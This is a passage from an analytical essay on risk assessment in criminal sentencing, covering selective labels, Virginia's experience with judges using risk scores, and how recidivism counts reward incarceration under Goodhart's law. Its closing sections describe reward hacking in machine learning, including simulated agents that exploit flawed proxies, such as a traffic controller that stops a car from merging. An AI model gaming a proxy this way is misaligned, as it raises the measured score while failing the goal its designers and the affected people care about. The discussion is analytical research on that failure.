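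The answer can also depend on what we assume about how judges decide. *Manski Bounds* (Tabarrok, 2008) gives Manski and Nagin's estimates for 13,197 young offenders under two assumptions. One is that judges choose the sentence most likely to prevent each person from reoffending. The other is that they confine the people at highest risk, whether or not confinement helps. The table shows the range of possible effects of confinement on the reoffending rate, in percentage points.

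| Earlier referrals to the juvenile justice system | If judges minimise reoffending | If judges confine the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 to +50 | −48 to +9 |
| One | −3 to +26 | −65 to +7 |
| Two or more | −4 to +13 | −65 to +2 |

If judges are already minimising reoffending, confining more people can reduce it by only a few points and may increase it a lot. If judges are confining the riskiest people, confinement could reduce reoffending a lot and can increase it only modestly. Manski and Nagin narrowed these ranges by also assuming that a person's court district affects their sentence but not how they respond to it. Confinement then raised reoffending in all three groups if judges were minimising reoffending, but lowered it among people with earlier referrals if judges were confining the riskiest. An algorithm that counts only reoffending would therefore confine nobody under the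 first assumption about judges and many people under the second.

### Reoffending rates by sentence in Missouri

The figures that Missouri gave its judges in 2010 would have steered an optimiser away from prison. The robbery case mentioned earlier comes from Missouri Sentencing Advisory Commission's *Smart Sentencing* (2010), which also lists the alternatives to a long prison term. The man is 20, with no earlier felonies and an above-average risk rating. For offenders with the same history and rating, the state's tool gave these results:

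| Sentence | Incarcerated again within two years | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five years of regular probation | 29.7% | $6,770 |
| Five years of probation with enhanced supervision | 29.7% | $8,960 |
| 120 days in prison, then probation | 39.2% | Not given |
| Five-year prison sentence, with about 3.1 years served and the rest on parole | 39.6% | $54,724 |

An algorithm that looked only for the lowest rate would choose probation, and including the expense would strengthen the case for it. The rates count people imprisoned within two years for a new offence or for breaking the conditions of supervision. The two years began at the start of probation or on release from prison, so time already served did not lower the rates.

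This doesn't prove that probation prevented more crime, because judges may again have imprisoned the riskier people. The gap was larger in the state's figures for felony stealing between 1995 and 2005, which Wolff reports without adjusting for risk. The reoffending rate was 19.1 percent after probation or another community sentence, 45.1 percent after 120 days in prison and 48 percent after a longer term. Wolff acknowledges that courts are more likely to imprison dangerous offenders, but still argues that relying too heavily on prison makes the public less safe. An algorithm that learned from these rates without adjusting for risk could recommend probation for people whom prison would have stopped from offending.

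Missouri later stopped putting this comparison in its reports to judges. The sample report in the Missouri Sentencing Advisory Commission's *User Guide 2015 ~ 2016* (2016) gives a single risk score for the offender but no reoffending rate for each possible sentence. The commission's *Annual Report 2015* (2018) still included an appendix on recidivism by criminal history, sentence and offence.

If the 2010 tool had started its two-year follow-up at sentencing, the robber who served 3.1 years would have been in prison throughout. The reoffending rate for prison would have been close to zero instead of 39.6 percent, while the rate for probation would have stayed at 29.7 percent. An algorithm that minimised only reoffending would then have recommended prison, which cost about eight times as much as regular probation.

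## How prison time distorts risk scores, and how scores lengthen sentences

An algorithm that chooses the sentence with the lowest reoffending figure favours prison, because the records leave out offences that prisoners would have committed if free. Most courts use tools that only predict reoffending. The same missing offences can make those tools err in the other direction, by underestimating how often people who were in prison would have offended outside.

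Suppose 100 people have the same recorded facts, and each would have a 60 percent chance of a recorded offence if free. Judges imprison 80 of them for the whole follow-up period and release the other 20, of whom 12 reoffend. A model that ignores the sentences finds 12 reoffenders among 100 people and learns a risk of 12 percent. If p is the share of a group whom judges imprison, the model learns

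(1 − p) × risk if released + p × risk if imprisoned

which here is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.12.

The error can reverse the ranking of two groups. Suppose a second group of 100 people has a 20 percent risk of reoffending if released, and judges imprison only ten of them. Eighteen of the other 90 reoffend, so the model learns a risk of 18 percent and rates this group as more dangerous than the first. A judge who trusted the scores would be more lenient with the first group, even though its members are more likely to reoffend if released.

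The error also affects comparisons between groups with equal risk. If courts imprison 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, and both have a 60 percent risk if released, the model learns 12 percent for the first and 36 percent for the second, so the group that courts treat more harshly gets the lower score. Label bias from policing may also push that group's score up, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

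The size of the error depends on when the follow-up period starts. PATTERN and RisCanvi start it at release, which avoids most of the error, but they still have no outcome for people who never leave prison. A tool that starts it at the date of assessment, as the company guide to COMPAS describes, is more prone to this error unless its developers correct for time in custody.

### Risk if released

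One fix is to drop the 80 prisoners and train the model on the 20 people who were free, but this works only if the 20 resemble the 80. Twelve of the 20 reoffended, so the model learns the correct rate of 60 percent.

Judges often know things that aren't in the records, such as a threat made in court. Suppose they used this knowledge to release the 20 safest of 100 people, who have a 40 percent risk, and imprisoned the other 80, who would have had a 65 percent risk if released. The average risk for all 100 is still 60 percent, but a model trained only on the 20 would estimate 40 percent. Nobody could find this mistake by checking the records, because nobody saw what the 80 would have done outside. This is called the *selective labels* problem, in which the outcome under release is known only for people whom earlier decision-makers released. Banks face it too, since they never learn whether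 a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

A model trained on people who were released can also overestimate the risk of those who were imprisoned. This happens if judges imprison people mainly for the seriousness of their offences, and those people are less likely than petty thieves to reoffend.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, set out what a model needs in order to estimate *counterfactual risk*, the chance of an outcome under one stated decision. Let T = 0 mean that the court releases a person and T = 1 that it imprisons them, and let Y⁰ be the outcome if the court releases them. The usual model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under whatever courts did in the past. The useful quantity is E[Y⁰ | X], and under three assumptions

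E[Y⁰ | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

so a model trained on released people gives the right answer. These are the assumptions behind the rule learned from COMPAS data (consistency, no unmeasured confounding and positivity) in a weaker form. They concern only the outcome under release, so every type of person must have some chance of release, though not necessarily of prison.

The assumption of no unmeasured confounding fails in the example with the 20 safest people, and no test of the data can confirm it. Coston and colleagues studied calls to a child welfare hotline, where staff decide whether to investigate a family and the outcome is another referral within six months. They consider the assumption plausible there because the data include most of the information the staff use. It is less plausible in sentencing, because a judge sees the defendant in person and may respond to things the data don't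 record. The positivity assumption also limits which defendants the model can be used for. If courts always imprison people convicted of murder, the data contain no evidence about how they would behave on probation.

A model can also go wrong when the decisions around it change. A naive model trained in a county that imprisons 80 percent of the first group gives them a score of 12 percent, but one trained in a county that imprisons 20 percent would give them 48 percent. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a review of how predictions affect decisions, that such scores may not carry over from one jurisdiction to another. They also describe what Koepke and Robinson call "zombie predictions", which overestimate risk because the training data predate a reform. For example, if a county has introduced services that help defendants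 avoid rearrest, a model trained on older records will rate today's defendants as more dangerous than they are. This error leads to harsher decisions, unlike hidden prison time, which usually leads to more lenient ones.

### Accuracy tests that reward the wrong model

An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the error in the 12 percent estimate. The naive model predicts 12 reoffenders among the 100 people, which matches the records, so it looks perfect. A model that correctly put the risk if released at 60 percent would look far too high.

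Testing only on released people is better, but it can mislead for the same reason as training on them. If judges released the 20 safest people, a model that predicts 40 percent passes the test even though the risk for the whole group is 60 percent. The test can also understate a model's ability. Coston and colleagues note that abuse hotline staff are more likely to investigate when the alleged abuser has a history of abuse, and that more information is available in these cases. A model may therefore distinguish high from low risk better among the investigated families than among those in the test, who weren't investigated.

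Their alternative is a doubly robust test, similar to Kim and Zubizarreta's method. It estimates everyone's risk if released, then corrects the estimates using their errors among people who were released. If courts release one in five people of a given type, each released person of that type counts as five in the correction, to account for similar people in prison. The test still can't correct for factors missing from the records, such as a threat made in court that nobody wrote down.

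Fairness adjustments have the same problem. Coston and colleagues prove that a model can be fair by both the usual measure and its counterfactual version only under strong conditions. They also find that existing methods for improving fairness on recorded outcomes can widen the disparity in the outcomes people would have had under the baseline decision.

### Rare violence and the offences that detention hides

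Hidden offences also matter in a dispute about whether courts should rely on labels such as "high risk of violence". Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, argues that violence before trial is too rare for existing tools to justify detention with much confidence. The argument uses the likelihood ratio, LR, which is the share of future violent offenders whom a tool flags divided by the share of everyone else whom it flags. If π is the share of defendants who would commit violence, the probability that a flag is correct is

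1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1/LR))

If 3 percent of people would commit a violent offence (π = 3 percent), half of a tool's flags are correct only if it flags those people at least 32 times as often as everyone else (a likelihood ratio, or LR, of 32). Pollanen puts the ratio for current tools between 2 and 6. In data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS flagged 39.6 percent of people with a later violent offence on record and 9.2 percent of the others, a ratio of 4.3. With that ratio and a 3 percent rate, about 12 percent of flags would be correct, and courts would detain eight or nine people to prevent one violent offence.

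The 3 percent rate covers only defendants whom courts released. If courts detained the most dangerous people, the rate among all defendants is higher, and a weaker tool might be good enough. Pollanen calls this the strongest objection to the argument and gives three answers.

A judge needs to know the risk of violence after release, which the rate among released defendants measures. If the true rate is higher, as Pollanen says it may be, a tool needs a lower ratio and the requirement of 32 is too strict. Pollanen is therefore wrong to say that a higher rate makes the analysis more conservative. The rate would have to be much higher for the tools to meet the requirement, though. Pollanen calculates that doubling it to 6 percent still leaves a requirement of about 16. For a tool with a ratio of 6, the top of the range, flags would be correct half the time if 14 percent of all defendants would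 commit violence. If courts release 70 percent of defendants and 3 percent of those commit violence, reaching 14 percent overall would require about 41 percent of detained defendants to commit violence if released.

Detention can also distort the likelihood ratio itself, which doubling the rate doesn't address. Suppose a tool flags 100 of 1,000 defendants, and that 20 of those flagged and 18 of the other 900 would commit violence if released. The ratio is 6.3, and 20 percent of flags are correct. Judges then detain 50 of the flagged defendants, including 16 of the 20 who would commit violence. Among released defendants, only 4 of the remaining 50 flags are correct, or 8 percent, and the ratio drops to 3.7. The tool looks worse than it is because judges have already detained most of the people it flagged correctly, though 80 percent of its flags were wrong even before anyone was detained.

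Pollanen's second answer is that detention prevents little violence. Pollanen cites the study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang mentioned earlier as showing that releasing marginal detainees (those on whom judges disagree) raised violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points. But the objection is about defendants whom every judge would hold, and the study, like other comparisons between judges, provides little evidence about them.

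The third answer is a dilemma. If detained people are far more dangerous than released people, judges can already identify them without a tool. If the tool performs poorly on released people, there is little reason to trust it on detained people. The second point is a fair warning, but the first doesn't show that a tool is useless, because judges may detain most of the dangerous people along with many harmless ones, and a tool could help identify the harmless ones.

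So Pollanen's main conclusion holds up better than the answers given for it. With the published ratios, most flags for rare violence are wrong unless the detained are extraordinarily dangerous. Flags for common outcomes are right much more often. If 25 percent of defendants would be rearrested for any offense, and a tool had a ratio of 4.3 for that outcome, 59 percent of its flags would be right. A developer can therefore make a tool look more reliable by predicting any arrest instead of violence, even though violence is the stronger reason to detain someone.

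### Why a high score can lead to prison

A court considering prison needs to know a person's risk of reoffending after a prison term as well as their risk if released, so even a perfect estimate of the risk if released is not enough. Suppose M has a 60 percent chance of reoffending on probation and a 58 percent chance in the same length of time after a prison term. N's chances are 40 and 25 percent. M has the higher score, but prison reduces N's risk more.

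While M and N are in custody, neither can commit crimes in the community, so custody prevents more offences by M. A high score is therefore relevant to incapacitation. Liu and colleagues use an umbrella to explain when a prediction is enough to make a decision. Someone can decide to take an umbrella from a forecast of rain alone, because umbrellas work the same way for everyone. Prescribing a drug is different, because the doctor needs to know whether it will help this patient. Prison is like the umbrella while it lasts, since it keeps everyone in custody from offending in the community. After release it is like the drug, since its effect depends on the person, and a risk score estimates only how likely someone is to reoffend, not how prison will change that likelihood.

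Decisions based on risk alone can miss the people who would benefit most. Cook County, Illinois, for a time used risk scores to recommend supervised release, which there means electronic monitoring. Liu and colleagues found in the county's data that the average effect of supervision on missed court dates was somewhat larger for riskier defendants, but also varied a good deal by race. A risk threshold therefore missed some people for whom supervision would have made more difference. Liu and colleagues also describe an American programme that required unemployed people to attend training if a model predicted a long spell on benefits. The predicted length was generally unrelated to how much the training helped.

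Officials still have good practical reasons to use risk. Risk is much easier to estimate than the effect of a decision, because nobody observes the same person both in prison and on probation. Some people may also think that the riskiest defendants should get the most attention, regardless of who benefits. Liu and colleagues accept such reasons but want officials to state them openly.

The confusion between risk and benefit comes partly from the tools' origins. Collins points out in the law review article *Punishing Risk* (2018) that developers first made them for prison and probation staff, who used high scores to decide who needed more treatment. The manual of one widely used tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, disclaims any use to "assist in establishing the just penalty". Yet by 2018, courts in more than 20 American jurisdictions were using risk tools at sentencing. The American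 Law Institute endorsed the practice in its 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state law. Collins calls the tools' use at sentencing "off-label", after the medical term for prescribing a drug for a condition it isn't approved to treat.

If a man left school early and has no job, a prison might respond to his high risk score with classes and job training, while a judge might respond with a longer sentence. Collins argues that sentencing by risk could therefore increase imprisonment, including for people who pose no danger to the public. The tools contribute to this by predicting any offence or arrest, however minor, and by using facts such as education and gender that have nothing to do with blame.

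Supporters reply that judges have always predicted reoffending, and that a tool helps them do it better. Removing the tools would not remove prediction from sentencing, but seeing a numerical score may lead judges to give the prediction more weight than they did before. Collins's argument doesn't establish whether judges do this.

### Pennsylvania's instrument

Pennsylvania's lawmakers ordered an instrument specifically for sentencing, so the objection about designers' intentions doesn't apply to it in the same way. Its design is also cautious. As the sentencing commission described it in 2018, the instrument identifies people at high or low risk of reoffending and recommends that the judge get more information about them, not that the sentence be longer or shorter. It makes no such recommendation for people in the middle.

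In *Compounding Injustice*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Laufer (2019) is more suspicious. Laufer quotes the commission's principle that courts should "match the level of service to the offender's risk to recidivate" and takes "level of service" to mean the severity of the sentence. This reading is probably too harsh, because service means treatment and supervision in the prison and probation work that Collins describes, and the commission goes on to discuss treatment. But a judge can read the principle the same way. If prison is the main service available, an instruction to give riskier people more service becomes an instruction to give them more prison.

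Laufer's other, stronger objection is that the commission treats a person's risk as fixed and ignores the possibility that the sentence may change it. A high-risk flag leads to a fuller investigation, but the judge cannot tell from the flag whether prison would make this person more or less likely to offend.

### Feedback through the criminal record

Most risk tools use criminal history, and some use earlier imprisonment, so a conviction or prison term today can raise a person's score at every later hearing. Shirvaikar and Lakshminarayan (2020), in *Social Determinants of Recidivism*, warn of a "vicious cycle" in which people who have spent a long time in prison always look like probable reoffenders. They divided about 10,000 people in North Carolina data from the 1980s into six groups of people with similar characteristics, and prison time helped predict recidivism in four of the groups.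 They ask whether time in prison causes reoffending or results from being caught in that cycle.

The process can start before any conviction. In Laufer's data on people charged in Philadelphia, 28.5 percent spent time in jail before trial, although courts refused bail to only 0.7 percent. Most of the other detainees had not paid their bail. Detained people are more likely to plead guilty, and the resulting conviction goes on their record. Someone who couldn't raise $1,000 for bail could therefore have a higher risk score at their next hearing.

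Laufer tried to measure how sentences compound, using 6,215 Philadelphia sentences from cases filed in 2011. The thesis compared people with similar risk factors, criminal records and severity of offence, and counted the further prison time courts gave them up to two years after their minimum term ended. Every 100 extra days in the original sentence were associated with about 13 more days later. Among 1,473 people convicted only of the same drug offence, the figure was about 9 days.

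The comparison can't show that the extra days in prison caused the later ones. Laufer acknowledges that judges may have seen signs of risk that the court summaries omit, and that juvenile records were unavailable. If Philadelphia's judges, like North Carolina's, imprisoned people who were riskier than their records showed, longer sentences would be followed by more prison time even if they didn't cause it.

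To show how risk classifications could compound over a lifetime, Laufer uses an urn containing one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Drawing blue stands for a high-risk classification, so everyone starts with a 50 percent chance of one. After one high-risk classification, the chance of another is 67 percent, and after two it is 75 percent. Someone first classified as low risk has a 33 percent chance of a high-risk classification the next time. After many draws, the proportion of blue balls is equally likely to settle anywhere between zero and one. Identical people can therefore end up with very different risk levels because of chance in their first few assessments.

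How far they diverge depends on how much each classification changes the chance of the next one. If every draw adds ten balls instead of one, the first high-risk classification raises the chance of another to 92 percent, and most people end up near one extreme. If it adds a tenth of a ball, the chance rises only to 52 percent, and nearly everyone stays close to the middle.

The average risk across everyone stays at 50 percent in all these versions, so this kind of feedback makes treatment more unequal without making it harsher overall. Real criminal records are less balanced than the urn, because a new conviction adds to the record but a low-risk classification doesn't erase an old one. This could push scores up over time. Ageing has the opposite effect in tools that give older people lower scores.

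A small bias in every assessment can add up too. Laufer's urn model gives race a weight of 0.01 each time, and Laufer concludes that, in the long run, the risk level goes to one for Black people and zero for white people. That would take far more assessments than anyone has. By the tenth assessment, the average gap is about 9 percentage points, which is still serious because the two groups started out identical. The model uses no data about real defendants, so it shows only that compounding is possible.

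### How Virginia's judges used the scores

The best evidence on whether scores lengthen sentences comes from Virginia. In the early 2000s, the state added risk assessments to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felony offenders and sex offenders. It wanted to keep many low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges could ignore the scores in either case.

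Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether judges responded to the recommendations by comparing people just above and just below the cut-offs, who had nearly the same scores but different recommendations. They estimated the new policy's overall effect by comparing how sentences changed for offenders it covered and for offenders it didn't.

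| Comparison | Difference in chance of incarceration | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent offenders just below the cut-off, compared with just above | −6 points | −23% |
| Sex offenders just above the cut-off, compared with just below | +6 points | +34% |
| Nonviolent offenders overall, after the policy | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Young nonviolent offenders relative to older ones, after the policy | +4 points | +12% |
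| The same, if judges had followed every recommendation (simulated) | +15 points | +53% |

Scores lengthened some sentences but shortened others by about as much. Suppose judges used to imprison 50 of 100 low-scoring offenders and 50 of 100 high-scoring ones, and now imprison 44 and 56. They still imprison 100 people in total. For nonviolent offenders, Stevenson and Doleac find no overall change, and their estimate is precise, which is good evidence that adding risk scores doesn't automatically increase imprisonment.

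Judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and their use of the scores appeared to decline over time. This weakens the hope that risk scores reduce incarceration.

Moving prison places from low-risk to high-risk people should also have reduced reoffending, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did, perhaps partly because the expected reduction was small. If the low scorers in the example had a 30 percent risk and the high scorers 50 percent, exchanging six prison places would prevent about one person in 200 from reoffending during the prison terms, an effect that is easy to miss.

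Stevenson and Doleac put more weight on age. Young people score high because age is one of the strongest predictors of crime, but judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency. When judges were lenient with young defendants whom the tool rated as high risk, they gave up some of the reduction in crime that the tool was supposed to deliver. This leniency makes sense if judges care about blame as well as safety, so researchers who treat every such decision as a failed prediction may overestimate how bad judges are at predicting.

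They also considered whether prison made high-risk people more likely to offend, cancelling out the benefit of holding them. They found that incarceration reduced recidivism for up to seven years after sentencing. Because that period includes time in prison, the finding doesn't rule out some harm after release. Another possible explanation is that reoffending is hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, their models explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending.

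The policy did not detectably affect racial disparities across the state, although Stevenson and Doleac can't rule out a moderate increase in the sentences of Black defendants relative to white ones. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants with high scores than with Black defendants with the same scores.

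For sex offenders, the tool could only authorise longer sentences, yet their incarceration rates and average sentences fell after its introduction. Judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may protect a judge from political criticism for being lenient. They couldn't measure whether reoffending changed, because most sex offenders were in prison throughout the available follow-up period.

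### The case for the tools

Reformers often adopt risk tools to reduce imprisonment, as Stevenson and Doleac (2018) note in a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia. The law professor Christopher Slobogin argues in *Just Algorithms* (2021) that the tools can do this. If judges overestimate how dangerous most defendants are, accurate scores should lead them to imprison fewer people. A simulation by Kleinberg and others, which Stevenson and Doleac cite, suggests that an algorithm for pretrial detention could reduce crime by up to 24 percent without increasing the jail population. In principle, a court could instead use the algorithm to detain fewer people with no rise in crime.

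In that simulation, courts follow the algorithm, but Virginia's judges often didn't. Liu and colleagues cite a 67 percent fall in pretrial detention in New Jersey after the state began using algorithmic risk assessment widely in 2017. But they warn that states tend to adopt these tools alongside other reforms, such as changes in how prosecutors work, so it is hard to tell how much of a fall is due to the tool. Officials who want less detention may both adopt a risk tool and reduce detention in other ways.

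How far Virginia's experience applies elsewhere is uncertain. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *Online Appendix*, list other states that use risk assessment at sentencing, including Alabama, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon. Those states' tools and rules may differ from Virginia's. The two researchers expect reluctance to imprison young people to be common, and they doubt a score can change sentencing much unless judges face a penalty for ignoring it.

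Requiring judges to follow the tool would make it more effective, but the results would depend on what it recommends. Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders was designed to divert people from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated strict compliance by judges and found that fewer people would have gone to prison or jail, but young defendants would have received longer sentences.

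## How this fits Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a paper on British monetary policy, that a regularity found in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A reoffending count relies on such a regularity. Among people who are free, those with fewer new charges have usually committed fewer new crimes. That relationship breaks down when an algorithm chooses sentences to keep charges low, because it can lower the count by keeping people in prison longer.

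The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar point in 1979, warning that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Campbell was worried about people corrupting the measure, whereas Goodhart's statement can hold even if nobody behaves badly. Manheim says in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) that the two noticed the problem independently and that Campbell was first, although the Campbell paper he cites came four years after Goodhart's.

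Neither of them set out a formal theory, and people now use the name "Goodhart's law" for several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimisation. It distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial versions. If the goal is to make people less inclined to offend, all four affect the reoffending count, though not equally.

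### The four variants

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, officials who pick whatever scores best are partly picking good luck. Suppose 20 courts each put 100 people on probation, and each person has a 40 percent chance of a new charge. By chance alone, the court with the lowest rate will typically have a rate of about 31 percent. Other courts that copied its methods would still have rates of around 40 percent.

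Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure avoids this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest version to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the expected exaggeration. Both can be right, because a statistician can predict that the figure for the court with the best result will get worse, but can't tell from the figures which court is actually best.

The harm that noise does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). When very large errors are common enough, better scores can go with worse results among the top scorers. The reoffending rate of 100 people has roughly normal errors, so this kind of noise probably does little damage, and it doesn't favour prison. Imprisonment, by contrast, introduces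 a systematic error that grows with the length of the sentence.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a measure reaches values at which its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was built for. A reoffending count that starts at sentencing has a similar limit. It becomes less sensitive to behaviour as the prison term gets longer, and stops responding to it once the term is as long as the follow-up period. For a person who would have 0.3 recorded offences a year while free, halving that rate lowers the chance of being counted as a reoffender within three years by 23 percentage points on probation, by 12 points with two years in prison, and by nothing with three.

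*Embedded Agency* notes that typical cases avoid extremal Goodhart and that optimising too hard leads away from typical cases. In sentencing, reaching the extreme takes no unusual optimisation. Courts already impose three-year terms, so an official who compares sentences by using a three-year count has reached the extreme even without an algorithm.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the system in a way that changes how the measure relates to the goal. The reoffending count depends on a causal chain: a person's inclination to offend leads to offences in the community, and some of those offences lead to charges. Prison acts on the middle of this chain by reducing the time a person has to offend in the community. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention, which can improve the measure without affecting the goal.

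*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a case in which a language model's longer answers tend to be better because they contain more information. A system that learns to reward length will get longer answers that are no better. Similarly, three years without a charge is a good sign in someone who was free to offend, but imprisoning someone for three years does not produce the change in behaviour that made a clean record a good sign.

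The count also leaves out offences that happen in prison and are handled internally. This is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding them. Similarly, a defendant might slant their answers to a risk questionnaire, and a minister might choose whichever follow-up period makes a policy look best.

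*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) discusses Goodhart's law as a problem of strategic behaviour. In its invented example, a state grants driving licences by predicted accident risk, and people move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their scores. The paper treats the possibility that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision as a separate failing. On this usage, the comparison between A and B may not be an example of Goodhart's law. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because secrecy and audits can deter people from gaming a score but would not solve the problem with A and B.

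### Why the causal variant matters most

The count would still reward prison without the noise in the charges, the self-interest or the extremes that some of the variants involve. If the police recorded every offence perfectly, a year in prison would still lower a three-year figure from 59 to 45 percent. The drop would be the same if nobody had anything to gain from the figure. Limiting sentences to one year would keep courts away from the extreme at which the figure reaches zero, but a one-year sentence would still lower it by 14 points.

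Of these changes, only giving everyone the same time at risk removes the reward for longer incarceration. The causal variant therefore explains most of the problem. The extremal variant describes its extreme case, and the adversarial variant concerns how often people exploit it.

Better data would not solve a causal problem, because Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the causal version of Goodhart's law can occur without uncertainty or any misunderstanding of the system. Even a court that knew exactly how prison affects each defendant would record an improvement when it locked people up.

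### A formal test

Machine-learning researchers study the same failure as *reward hacking*, in which a system raises the number it was built to raise and does badly at what its designers wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J₁ be the average score of a decision rule on the proxy, J₂ its average score on the true goal, and Π the set of rules available. The proxy and the goal are *hackable* if Π contains two rules, π and π′, for which

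J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, the proxy ranks π′ higher and the true goal ranks π higher.

Let π put a person on probation and π′ send the same person to prison for three years. The reoffending rate in the three years after sentencing is 59 percent under π and zero under π′, so prison scores better on the proxy. Whether prison also scores better on the true goal depends on what that goal is. The table gives the total harm over ten years, measured in recorded offences, for someone who starts at 0.3 offences a year.

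| What the true goal counts | Probation | Three years in prison | Hackable with this pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences, if prison has no effect on later behaviour | 3.0 | 2.1 | No |
| Offences, if each year in prison raises the rate by 20% | 3.0 | 3.63 | Yes |
| Offences plus 0.5 for each year in custody, if prison has no effect on later behaviour | 3.0 | 3.6 | Yes |

In the first row, prison is better on both measures, so this pair shows no hacking. A year in custody prevents 0.3 offences, and the goal includes no penalty for custody. The result is different in the third row, where a year in custody counts as worse than 0.3 offences. Whether the metric fails the test can therefore depend entirely on how much weight the goal gives to liberty.

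The definition can also miss a bad failure. The proxy gives three-year and ten-year sentences the same perfect score, and a tie doesn't count as hacking. But if the shorter sentence is 2.9 years, the proxy scores the ten-year sentence higher, while the goal in the third row scores the 2.9-year sentence much higher.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot to show how easily an omission causes trouble. The robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot's reward covers the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a result above one the owner prefers. If it covers only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave details out as long as all of them together matter less than any one detail left in. A reoffending count leaves out lost liberty, the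 cost of prison and everything after the follow-up period, which together can easily matter more than one new charge.

However, meeting the definition is only a weak criticism of a proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available rules include every way of randomising, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true goal gives every rule the same score. Suppose three sentences score 0, 1 and 2 on the proxy and 0, 1.5 and 2 on the goal, so both rank them the same way. Giving everyone the middle sentence scores 1 on the proxy and 1.5 on the goal. Giving 55 percent of people the best sentence and 45 percent the worst scores 1.1 on both, which is higher than the middle sentence on the proxy but lower on the goal.

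Whether a proxy is safe depends on the options it is used to choose between. Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of rules. If a court could choose only between two kinds of community supervision, everyone would have the same time at risk, and a reoffending count might never contradict the goal. The same count becomes unsafe once prison is an option, because people in prison have less time at risk.

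*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition of hacking by Skalse and colleagues is too restrictive and that a definition needs a threshold for how bad the true result must be. Its own definition starts from a reference rule, such as what courts do now, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true goal under that rule. Hacking occurs if the rule that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the reference rule.

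The 300 hypothetical defendants from the earlier section on optimisers meet this stricter test. If courts now detain only the 100 riskiest people, and each detention counts as 0.3 of a reoffence, the total loss is 55. Across the defendants, the correlation between the proxy loss and the true loss is 0.87, so the count looks like a good stand-in. The rule that does best on the proxy detains everyone, which raises the total loss to 90.

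*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a more recent paper on AI training, uses this definition to prove that, under its assumptions, the rule that scores best on a repaired reward function does at least as well on the true goal as the reference rule. This is a mathematical guarantee, not a measurement of how often current AI systems hack their rewards. For sentencing, the equivalent would be a guarantee of doing no worse than judges do now, which is weak if judges already imprison too many people.

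### Stronger optimisers and fixed formulas

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran early experiments on what happens when an optimiser becomes more capable. They used nine flawed proxies to train programs in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a video game. They varied model size and, in some cases, training length or the precision of the available actions. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the programs became more capable, and in four of those it fell abruptly.

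In one traffic simulation, a program controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller models let the car join, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped the car before it could join. This raised the average speed, because the more numerous cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stopped car made no progress. A reoffending count rewards prison in much the same way, since it improves when someone is kept out of the community.

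Pan and colleagues also describe proxies with the wrong *scope*, which measure the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors traffic only on its motorways may push congestion onto local streets. A count that starts at sentencing is too limited in both time and place, because it stops at the end of the follow-up period and mostly ignores what happens inside prisons.

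Abrupt failure is possible in sentencing too. Suppose an algorithm picks the sentence with the lowest total harm, counting each person who reoffends as 1 and each year in prison as 0.15. If it can recommend at most a year, it chooses probation, which totals 0.59 compared with 0.60 for a year. If it can recommend up to three years, it chooses three, which totals 0.45. If the true harm of a year in prison is 0.3, the real total has risen from 0.59 to 0.90. The error in the objective had no effect until the algorithm could recommend longer sentences.

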